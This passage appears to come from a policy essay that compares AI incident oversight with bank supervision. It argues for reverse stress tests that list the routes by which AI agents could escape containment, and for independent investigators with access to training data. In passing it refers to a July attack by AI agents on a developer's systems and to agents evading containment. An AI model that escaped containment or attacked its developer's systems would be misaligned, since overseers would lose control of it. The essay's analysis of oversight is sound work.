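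A bank supervisor can legally require a bank to provide information. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong suggested a law requiring an investigation once an incident reaches a set severity. METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has since announced a pilot that gives METR and three other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. But Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material.

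Access does not guarantee change either. Supervisors had found serious weaknesses at both Credit Suisse and SVB long before the two banks failed.

A duty to act addresses the risk that a board approves a reverse stress test and then ignores it. The British rule contains such a duty, but a board can avoid it by calling every danger remote. A rule with a clear trigger would be harder to avoid. For example, it could require staff to stop a test if they cannot explain a warning within 30 minutes.

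But a strict duty discourages staff from being candid, because each route they write down may lead to expensive work. The FSA and the EU avoided linking capital requirements directly to firms' own assessments for a similar reason. A reasonable compromise would require developers to act only on routes in which every step has already happened, and let them discuss more speculative routes in confidence. An outside evaluator with a legal right to see the incident records could then check that staff had not left out a route to avoid the work.

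### Gaps found and gaps missed

One reason to do the exercise is that a few people from different departments could produce a first list of routes in days or weeks. Responding to an attack takes far more staff time. According to Mediafax, one source told Reuters that OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work in August. The exercise can also connect facts that different teams already have. In early July, OpenAI's leaders for incident detection and response did not realise that the message board existed or what it meant, although other staff had seen it. Working on one list of routes would have given both groups a reason to compare what they knew.

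Critics can reply that a list also makes people feel safe once they have dealt with everything on it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July after staff had repaired the damage they knew about, and the agents were on the internet again the next day. People writing a reverse stress test might similarly have isolated the shared service and overlooked a different path. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

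Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on how a developer uses the list. The list gives a developer good reason to repair the gaps on it, but it is poor evidence that no others exist. The July attack supports the exercise mainly because breaking the links that staff could have named would have been enough to interrupt it. A more capable group of agents might succeed using only links that nobody had named.

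Developers can measure this problem better than banks can, because agents misbehave much more often than banks fail. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. A developer could date its list of routes, wait a year and ask an outsider to check how many of that year's incidents had followed a listed route. If 60 out of 80 had, the list would have missed a quarter. The outsider would have to reject vague entries such as "agents get out somehow", which would match almost any incident.
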